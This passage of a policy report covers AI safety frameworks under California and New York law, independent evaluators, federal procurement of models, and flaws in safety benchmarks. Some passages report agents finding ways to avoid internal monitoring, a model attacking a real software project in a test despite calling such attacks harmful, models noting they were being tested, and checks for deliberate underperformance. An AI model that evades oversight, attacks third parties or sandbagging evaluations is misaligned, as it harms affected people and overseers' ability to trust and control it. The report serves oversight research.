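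It is harder to say whether this was enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model itself, though OpenAI adds further filters around it. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but gives no figure for the refusal rate. A critic had made a similar complaint about the High tier in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, saying it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. AISI's test doesn't show whether the safeguards were sufficient, because AISI ran it with them off. OpenAI therefore decided both that its model was dangerous and that its own safeguards had dealt with the danger.

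OpenAI has since added more internal steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, staff use and public release, and the company now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

### How the frameworks became law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards they apply. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it leaves each developer to set its own thresholds. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's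 attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The developer's own threshold therefore determines whether it has complied. Suppose two companies build equally capable models that solve 65% of the same hacking tasks. Company A has promised extra safeguards at 60% and company B at 80%. If both release without those safeguards, only A has broken the law, although the danger is the same. A developer also takes on more legal risk by making specific promises than by making vague ones.

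OpenAI, for example, has designated its Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53 and also uses it as its public summary for the EU Code of Practice. The document has three cyber tiers, and the top one repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and OpenAI judges what is acceptable. A state lawyer who wanted to enforce the halt would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework, which the Frontier Governance Framework mentions as a companion, also counts under SB 53.

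The legal document is broader in other respects. It uses California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, far below the scale of harm in the Preparedness Framework. It also includes harmful manipulation, which covers much of what OpenAI had dropped as persuasion, so legal categories can put a risk back on a company's list. But the manipulation entry has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

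OpenAI can change the document under its legal department's oversight, but it has to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework also has a marginal-risk clause, which OpenAI can use only if it announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign it on condition that amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act, which applies from January 2027, requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. The amendments replaced a judgement that a court could have made about the model with one about whether the company followed its framework.

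There were good reasons for this choice. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to be sure which policies will work. Lawmakers may lock in a bad rule if they act early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. AISI's experience suggests that if a legislature had written a hacking benchmark into law in 2025, models would probably have exhausted it within a year. The unreasonable-risk standard in New York's first version would have avoided that problem, but courts would have had to apply it with little settled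 science.

### Checking the company's conclusion

The approach depends on outsiders being able to check the company's claims. In its risk report, Anthropic said the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

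METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with much of the argument for it. This matters for the next model, because an assurance that rests on a model's limited ability weakens as ability grows. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would judge from the published report.

Access has since increased. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In an earlier exercise, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a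 non-profit research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, at all, a gap that no benchmark of the finished model would have revealed.

California passed two laws on evaluators in 2026. One calls for standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ people to audit AI systems, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced companies and set standards for an adequate audit. Companies currently choose which evaluators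 to admit. In its framework for regulators, OpenAI says only that it may consult outside experts.

The EU is working on the same problem. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where its AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An independent evaluator would be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The AI Office published its views in October and may still change them.

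### Access and independence

Evaluators need a company's cooperation to see anything important, which gives the company influence over them even when it isn't paying them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed the evaluator bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to being careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. The problem is worse when the company also pays the evaluator. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

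Evaluators paid from pooled money would still depend on companies for access. In a letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as their own safety staff and leave them full editorial control. A company would find it harder to drop one critical group if the others were likely to report the same fault. However, few people are qualified to do this work, and they move between outside groups and the companies. Since working on the Carnegie guide to SB 53, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

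A legal duty to hire an evaluator also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues concluded that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A duty to file an audit report encourages companies to do the minimum, but a right for evaluators to enter, inspect internal records and publish is harder to satisfy with paperwork.

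The access seems to have been worth having so far, despite the conflicts. METR published an unfavourable judgement of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic gave METR's staff closer access afterwards. But this record covers only a few months and a handful of companies that chose to cooperate, and outsiders don't know what the evaluators decided to leave out. None of these evaluators can change a developer's threshold or stop a release. If METR had rejected Anthropic's conclusion outright, Anthropic would still have been held to its own framework under SB 53, although the attorney general would have had more reason to ask whether the company had described its risks honestly.

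## What do public buyers and health regulators do with model cards?

Unlike these evaluators, a public buyer can turn a model down. US federal agencies have used this power mainly to ask for documents. Since December 2025, they have had to request a model card or a similar document whenever they seek offers for a large language model.

The instruction comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out the president's policies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), usually called M-26-04, implements President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

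### How neutrality became paperwork

The order sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan, so developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

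The neutrality principle is especially hard to check because it depends on whether a developer encoded a judgement on purpose, and the model's answers are not enough to establish that. The principle also exempts judgements that users can see, so a developer that breaks the rule by hiding an instruction to favour one party could arguably comply by publishing it.

M-26-04 tells agencies to get enough information from the vendor to decide whether a model complies, and lists four things they must request.

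| Request | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's account of appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Model, system or data card | A summary that often covers training, known risks and benchmark scores; few vendors produce all three types |
| User resources | Tutorials or developer guides |
| Feedback channel | A general inbox or a named contact |

Only the feedback channel is explicitly tied to the two principles, because users are supposed to report violations through it. A vendor could supply all four items without mentioning political bias.

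An agency that wants more information can ask for the vendor's own bias tests and the methods behind them. OMB gives the example of prompt pairs. A tester makes the same request twice with the politics reversed, perhaps asking for one speech supporting a tax cut and another opposing it, and compares the answers. The agency can also ask for benchmark scores on bias, honesty or accuracy, and for the standing instructions that shape the model's replies. But the vendor chooses the prompts, and OMB sets no passing score.

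OMB also tells agencies that they should mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which would help an agency end the contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the memo does not ban any particular model, but a vendor that fails a material requirement could also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain federal money through false statements. This gives vendors a strong reason to keep their documents accurate but a weaker reason to look hard for bias, since a vendor that never runs a test has no result that could contradict its model card.

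In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards and lets vendors evaluate themselves. Her example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released its Grok 4 model without a system card. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception and political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce them. The card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias", but an agency that received it would still have the kind of document it had to request.

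Hickok also complains that reports of bad answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. That is a fair criticism, although M-26-04 separately requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations. Her complaint about existing contracts is harder to answer, because agencies have to add the new terms to these only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. xAI's 18-month deal, signed in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency, could run into 2027 without the new terms.

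### Testing the use instead of the model

M-26-04 covers any language model that an agency buys, whatever its intended use, with exceptions such as national security systems. An earlier OMB memo, M-25-21 of April 2025, classifies AI by how it is used. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, explain that it treats AI as "high-impact" if it has a significant effect on such things as civil rights, health, or access to housing and government services. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including law enforcement risk assessments and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. The memo's definition of AI covers chatbots and also simpler tools, such as the logistic regression, a standard statistical method, that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to estimate patients' care needs.

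For a high-impact use, an agency has to follow minimum practices or stop using the system. The practices include an impact assessment, monitoring after launch, and testing before launch that reflects the results expected in real use. If the agency cannot inspect the model itself, it has to test the model by asking it questions and examining the answers. A companion memo, M-25-22, requires contracts to ensure compliance with these practices.

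If a benefits office wanted a chatbot to tell applicants whether they qualify, under M-26-04 it would collect the vendor's model card, perhaps with a benchmark score for honesty. Under M-25-21, the office would also have to test the chatbot on questions like those its applicants ask. It would probably learn from that test how often the chatbot wrongly told people they didn't qualify, which it could not learn from a general honesty score.

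Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, provide some evidence that testing models on the specific task matters even for routine office work. They gave several models the same scoring guide and asked them to judge how far 91 model policies dealt with five subjects, such as national security and civil rights, then did the same with 883 more documents. In more than a third of cases, Grok put over 80% of the weight on a single subject. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several aims. In a rule on exporting AI technology, they picked out the cybersecurity and audit provisions, while Grok treated the rule mainly as an export control.

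A model like that could pass a prompt-pair test and still give an official a misleading summary. Carvão and colleagues did not establish what caused the differences, and an update could change any of the models. An agency would therefore have to repeat such a test from time to time.

M-25-21 has weaknesses of its own. The office that tests a system is often the one that wants to use it, and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Outsiders also see little of the process. Hickok reported in March 2026 that the government's combined inventory of its AI uses was months overdue and still incomplete, and that the public knew little about its language models beyond their names.

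### What the General Services Administration tests

The General Services Administration (GSA) does much of the practical work, negotiating contracts for other agencies to use. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that 43 agencies had signed up for its AI deals within a few months. An enterprise licence was priced at $1 or less, which is less than an agency pays for an hour of staff time to read a system card.

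GSA also runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out models. FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions* describes a dashboard that shows, among other things, how well a model performs in certain uses and how likely it is to reveal information it shouldn't. Agencies can rerun the tests whenever they like. GSA has given no general advice on how often to rerun them, and its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said such advice would be "kind of a platitude" until his staff understood the particular use.

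In March 2026 GSA announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". That would bring GSA's testing closer to what M-25-21 requires. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, GSA did not respond to questions about its current tests, its scoring or whether it would publish the results. USAi has since become a paid service, and an official quoted in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) presented testing as part of what agencies pay for. A small agency may well be better off using GSA's tests than running its own, as long as it doesn't assume they test the way it will use the AI.

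Grok is the best-documented case of how a public buyer responds to evaluation results. When GSA signed the deal with xAI, an official said the agency's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met GSA guidelines, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. A few months later, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) described an internal GSA report that found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns, but left it on the list of products that agencies can buy. A senior official, Josh Gruenbaum, said GSA had followed established procedures.

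The two findings may not conflict, since a model can be acceptable with filters and unsafe without them. But GSA treated Grok as too risky for its own platform and suitable for other buyers, and it did not publish the report that might have explained why. GSA may have had good reasons to overrule the report, but unless it gives them, outsiders cannot tell whether it weighed the report or ignored it.

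The acceptable use policy may be the most consequential of the four documents. Anthropic's policy prohibits using its models for surveillance or weapons development, and the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. The dispute over permitted uses began at the Pentagon, largely outside the scope of M-26-04, and FedScoop reports that it led to a governmentwide ban on Anthropic.

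### Three drafts of a contract clause

OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. That month, GSA published the first draft of a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it changed the neutrality duty twice before the clause took effect. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) analyse the June version in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* gives the final terms.

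| | March draft | June draft | In force from 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Ensure that it follows them | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government testing | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, but it must reveal the benchmarks if it acts against a vendor over bias | It keeps the right to run automated tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
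| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs | Capped, at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |

Keeping the benchmarks secret made sense because a vendor cannot train a model to pass questions it has never seen. But an unpublished test would then have defined neutrality, and under the March draft a company could have lost a contract without learning which answers had counted against it.

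*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft. After GSA replaced most of the neutrality language, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop (*'Hallelujah'*) that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" could mean different things to different officials.

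The final clause no longer lists the two principles and largely drops the vendor's duty to be neutral, but vendors must still hand over, on request, documents and testing methods connected with the principles, including neutrality. Vendors must also report within seven days any material change that makes a model more biased, less safe or less truthful. This requirement depends on vendors looking for such changes.

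### Health software and the 31 attributes

The US health department's technology office had tried a much more detailed version of the same idea in HTI-1, a rule it issued in December 2023 for software that holds patients' records. Certification under the office's programme is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, so the main suppliers take part.

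From January 2025, a certified product that included the supplier's own predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of the tool. These include who developed and funded it, which patients it is for, which uses its developers warn against, what data they trained it on, how they checked it for fairness and how accurate it was in testing. The supplier also had to manage the tool's risks and publish a summary of how it did so.

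HTI-1 sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the hospital to decide whether a tool is good enough, which is how the first model cards were supposed to work. It also handles missing information better than M-26-04 does. For several attributes, including validation on outside data, the software must show when the information is not available, so a hospital can see when nobody has reported testing the tool on patients elsewhere.

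In December 2025 the same office proposed HTI-5, which would remove these model card requirements along with many other certification rules. It described the proposal as deregulation that would cut software developers' costs and give them more room to innovate.

There is a reasonable case for the repeal. A doctor with a few minutes per patient is unlikely to open a list of 31 attributes, and every supplier has to keep the list current whether or not anyone reads it. But a hospital committee choosing between two sepsis tools could use the list to compare which patients each supplier had tested its tool on, and a small hospital has little power to demand this information without a rule. The benefit depends on how many committees use the list, so tracking how often hospitals open the attributes, and whether they ever reject a tool because of them, would be a better test of HTI-1 than counting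 the suppliers that comply.

### What the cards contain

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a different project from the similarly named EvalCards, is the largest recent study of evaluation reporting. It gathers existing results from leaderboards and public databases and shows what is missing from each. The researchers based the list of fields on a review of 52 papers and refined the system through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper).

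The system attaches four signals to the results.

| Signal | Question it answers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record contain the basic settings needed to run the test again? | 96.5% of records lack at least one |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is there? | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
| Provenance | Did the developer or somebody else report the result? | Only one party reported 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark |
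| Comparability | Do different reports of the same result agree? | In 94 of 181 groups with several reporters, scores differed by more than the 5% threshold |

The missing settings can matter a great deal. The limit on answer length is missing most often, from 95.6% of records. Such a limit explains DeepSeek-R1's poor ranking in the trial of the proposed EU index. For benchmarks in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks, every record lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

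Some of these figures make the problem look worse than it is. Reuel and colleagues found matching descriptive cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably has no such card in their system, and the 10.7% partly measures what they could collect automatically. A setting missing from a database may also appear in a developer's own report. The 98.2% figure means that hardly anyone has checked the results, but most of the lone reporters are outsiders. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on tasks with tools and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The comparison of scores uses the same threshold for every benchmark and ignores random variation, so some of the 94 disagreements may be due to chance.

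For the 180 pairings where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none, which is troubling for a buyer who relies on vendors' documents.

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A buyer worried about risk would most need the sections on limitations and evaluation.

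Large companies publish longer documents, but these leave out a lot too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, although many of the indicators changed between the two editions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index measures public disclosure, and a federal agency can obtain more information under contract. But xAI was selling Grok to the government at the time, despite disclosing little publicly.

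### What a blank field tells a buyer

A card can satisfy a rule without affecting anyone's decision. The official who collects it may be buying for a whole department with no particular use in mind yet, and the office that later uses the model may never see the card. The card usually describes the model in general, while the office needs to know about a particular task. Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy staff, who said they had little time to piece together technical results and needed clear takeaways. Even an unread card can be useful later, because it records the vendor's claims, and an agency can hold the vendor to them in a dispute.

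A more interesting defence of model cards is that their blanks are informative. Reuel and colleagues designed their system to show readers which fields are missing, without grades or pass marks, so that they can weigh the omissions. The idea has a basis in economics. If buyers know that a seller has information and could easily reveal it, they can take its omission as a sign of bad news.

How much a buyer can infer from a missing test result depends on how often vendors leave results out. Suppose that 30% of models do badly on a bias test and that vendors know their own results. If vendors usually publish good results, a missing result suggests that the model did badly. If hardly any vendors publish results, a buyer learns little from a missing one.

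| | Most vendors publish | Few vendors publish |
|---|---|---|
| Good results left blank | 10% | 95% |
| Bad results left blank | 70% | 99% |
| Chance that a model did badly if the field is blank | 75% | 31% |

In the first market, a blank should worry the buyer because it raises the chance of a bad result from 30% to (0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 75%. In the second, it raises the chance only to 31%. The records that Reuel and colleagues collected look more like the second market, at least for test settings, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about a particular vendor from a missing setting.

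An omission from a model card would be more informative if every vendor had to answer the same question or state that it had no answer, as HTI-1 requires for some attributes. M-26-04 requires agencies to ask for a card but does not specify its fields, so leaving out political bias does not show that a vendor declined to answer a question about it. An agency can still ask for the vendor's bias tests under the optional part of the memo, and a refusal would be informative.

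## How well do the scores track the risk?

A buyer who does get a vendor's bias score still has to work out what it measures. Developers may distort scores once money or legal duties depend on them, but even an honestly run test can mislead, because its questions may measure something other than the risk it is named after.

### From an idea of bias to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level framework that social scientists use to measure disputed ideas such as democracy. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "bias". The systematised concept is one explicit definition that ties the word to things people can observe. The instrument is the questions, the scoring rule and the method of adding up the results. The measurement is the resulting number.

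The table applies these levels to BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which its designers introduced in *BBQ* (2021).

| Level | In BBQ | What this step leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Unfair treatment of people because of the group they belong to | Nothing yet |
| Systematised concept | A model's reliance on stereotypes about nine categories, such as race and gender, when it answers questions | Biases outside the American setting, and bias in other tasks, such as ranking job applicants |
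| Instrument | 58,492 multiple-choice questions with separate scores for accuracy and bias | The questions people ask in real use |
| Measurement | For example, at most 67.5% accuracy on ambiguous questions among the models of 2021 | The reason for each wrong answer |

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a background concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept precisely. This excludes people who could help with the definition but not the code, such as members of a group that a model might insult.

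In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is "not answerable", because the passage contains nothing about strength. Other questions supply the missing facts, and the model should use them even if they contradict a stereotype. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) lists the four results that BBQ's designers proposed: accuracy and a bias score for each of the two kinds of question. A bias score near zero indicates little bias.

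A model that answers "John" may have relied on a stereotype or reasoned badly. Both errors lower accuracy equally, as an invented example with 1,000 questions shows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to 500 clear questions | 475 | 375 |
| Right answers to 500 ambiguous questions | 400 | 450 |
| Overall accuracy | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | 90 | 25 |

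A buyer who saw only the accuracy would choose model A, which gives stereotyped answers more than three times as often. The bias scores would reveal the difference, but they can also mislead on their own, since a model that answered at random would score close to zero.

Recent commercial releases often report accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ as their only bias result, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The ranking on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore improve its published bias figure by improving its model's reading comprehension, without making the model less biased.

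### Evidence from hundreds of benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

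These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two experts read, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A benchmark may also be better than the paper that describes it.

Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Leaving these out does little harm when a research paper ranks ten models, but it matters a lot when a score must meet a legal threshold. Under China's 90% rule, if each check samples 1,000 independent answers, a model that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time will pass about one check in six by chance, and a model that does so 91% of the time will fail about one in eight.

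Desai and colleagues tested validity by checking whether benchmarks on the same subject rank models similarly. Ability benchmarks mostly did, but those for reasoning and knowledge also ranked models so similarly to each other that they hardly seem to measure different things. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often agreed weakly or not at all. The scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as the subject did (0.275 against 0.138), and benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another whatever they tested.

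Safety benchmarks that agree only weakly may still be sound. Desai and colleagues point out that safety has many sides, and two benchmarks may reflect different but reasonable definitions of it. This helps benchmark designers more than the officials who rely on benchmarks, because if a rule asked only for "a bias benchmark", each vendor could choose one whose definition of bias suited its model.

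### Safety scores that rise with ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how much safety benchmarks add to ordinary tests of ability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the same statistical method as the index later proposed for the EU, and correlated this score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. A positive correlation in the table means that more capable models tended to look safer, and a negative one means that they tended to look less safe.

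| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Using the facts in a passage despite a stereotype | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
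| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams is 0.82. ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores were therefore about as closely correlated with general ability as the two maths sections are with each other. The two halves of BBQ correlated with general ability in opposite directions, so an average of them would have been hard to interpret.

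A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate. A more capable model probably does repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. But the score adds little to what a capability test has already shown, and a developer can use it to present ordinary progress as safety work, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The problem is worse for deliberate misuse, because greater ability can raise a model's TruthfulQA score while also making the model more useful to an attacker.

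Those models are now old, but Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour still correlated more strongly with ability rankings than with one another. This held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

Vanschoren, one of the three researchers behind the proposed EU index, nevertheless wants regulators to use safety benchmarks as well. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, he argues that a model of middling ability can still have harmful tendencies that an ability score misses. He would give every model a cheap ability test and a check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold, or were meant for sensitive uses, would take the expensive safety tests. He admits that most safety benchmarks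 are immature.

The 2024 correlations partly support him, because the sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI tests measured something that ability scores did not, though ETHICS would have added almost nothing. A regulator who adopted his plan would have to check each benchmark this way before choosing it, and check again as models changed.

### Dangers that few questions cover

A valid test is little use to a regulator if it measures the wrong danger. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six well-known benchmarks with the dangerous abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, too many to read, so a language model labelled them. On 597 questions that human experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, again on a scale where 1 is perfect.

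None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Only 31 concerned hacking, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More than 100,000 counted as tests of hallucination. Most of these were ordinary exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, where any wrong answer could count as a false statement.

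The zeros apply to six benchmarks, most of which test general knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio's biosecurity tests, although they noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on them. They also excluded coding benchmarks. MLE-Bench, which is in the basket for the proposed EU index, tests machine-learning engineering, a large part of AI research. They put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88%, but only by counting every question about hallucination or bias. Just 642 questions, or 0.3%, concerned manipulation itself. Their study is good evidence that developers' favourite public benchmarks neglect the Code's gravest risks, but weaker evidence that nobody tests for them.

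Developers and government institutes have since filled part of the gap, for example with AISI's simulated company network for hacking tests, Anthropic's tests of AI research ability and OpenAI's work on whether GPT-6 Astra can underperform without being noticed. Much of this work appears only in developers' reports, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

Public benchmarks still have much the same gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks, 68% relied on a single exchange with the model, and 79% reduced safety mainly or entirely to a pass rate. Most would count a rude joke and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each, because only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. Of those 36, 14 gave a principled reason for their scale.

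Measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles have a related weakness. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 such measures from 257 papers. About 57% examined the model, 43% its output and 25% how people interacted with that output (some measures did more than one). Few came with guidance on which values indicate a problem, so a regulator who adopted one would usually have to choose its own threshold.

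### Answering questions and taking actions

Most of these benchmarks test a model's answers to questions, which can be a poor guide to its actions. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models were better at recognising acceptable behaviour but also more often told users what they wanted to hear.

AISI found a sharper contrast between what one model said and what it did. During an AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, though the institute says no harm resulted. AISI later replayed the scenario and published its account in October. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. But telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

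A questionnaire would have recorded the right answer. One scenario, run with cyber safeguards off, shows that a model can give the right answer and still act differently, but not how often this happens. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Tests of AI agents' actions have their own sources of error. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) divides these tests into three stages: setting the tasks, simulating the people or surroundings the agent deals with, and judging the result. In one airline booking benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. In a simulated shop, changing the program that played the customer moved agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points.

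Caban argues that such losses multiply. If the three stages preserved 70%, 80% and 75% of the information a tester wanted, the whole test would preserve at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

or 42%. He offers this as a heuristic, and he could not measure all three stages for any benchmark he examined. Errors could also partly cancel out, for example if the tasks were too easy and the judge too strict. Still, a test with three mediocre stages can be much worse than any of them looks alone.

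### Does a test need a theory behind it?

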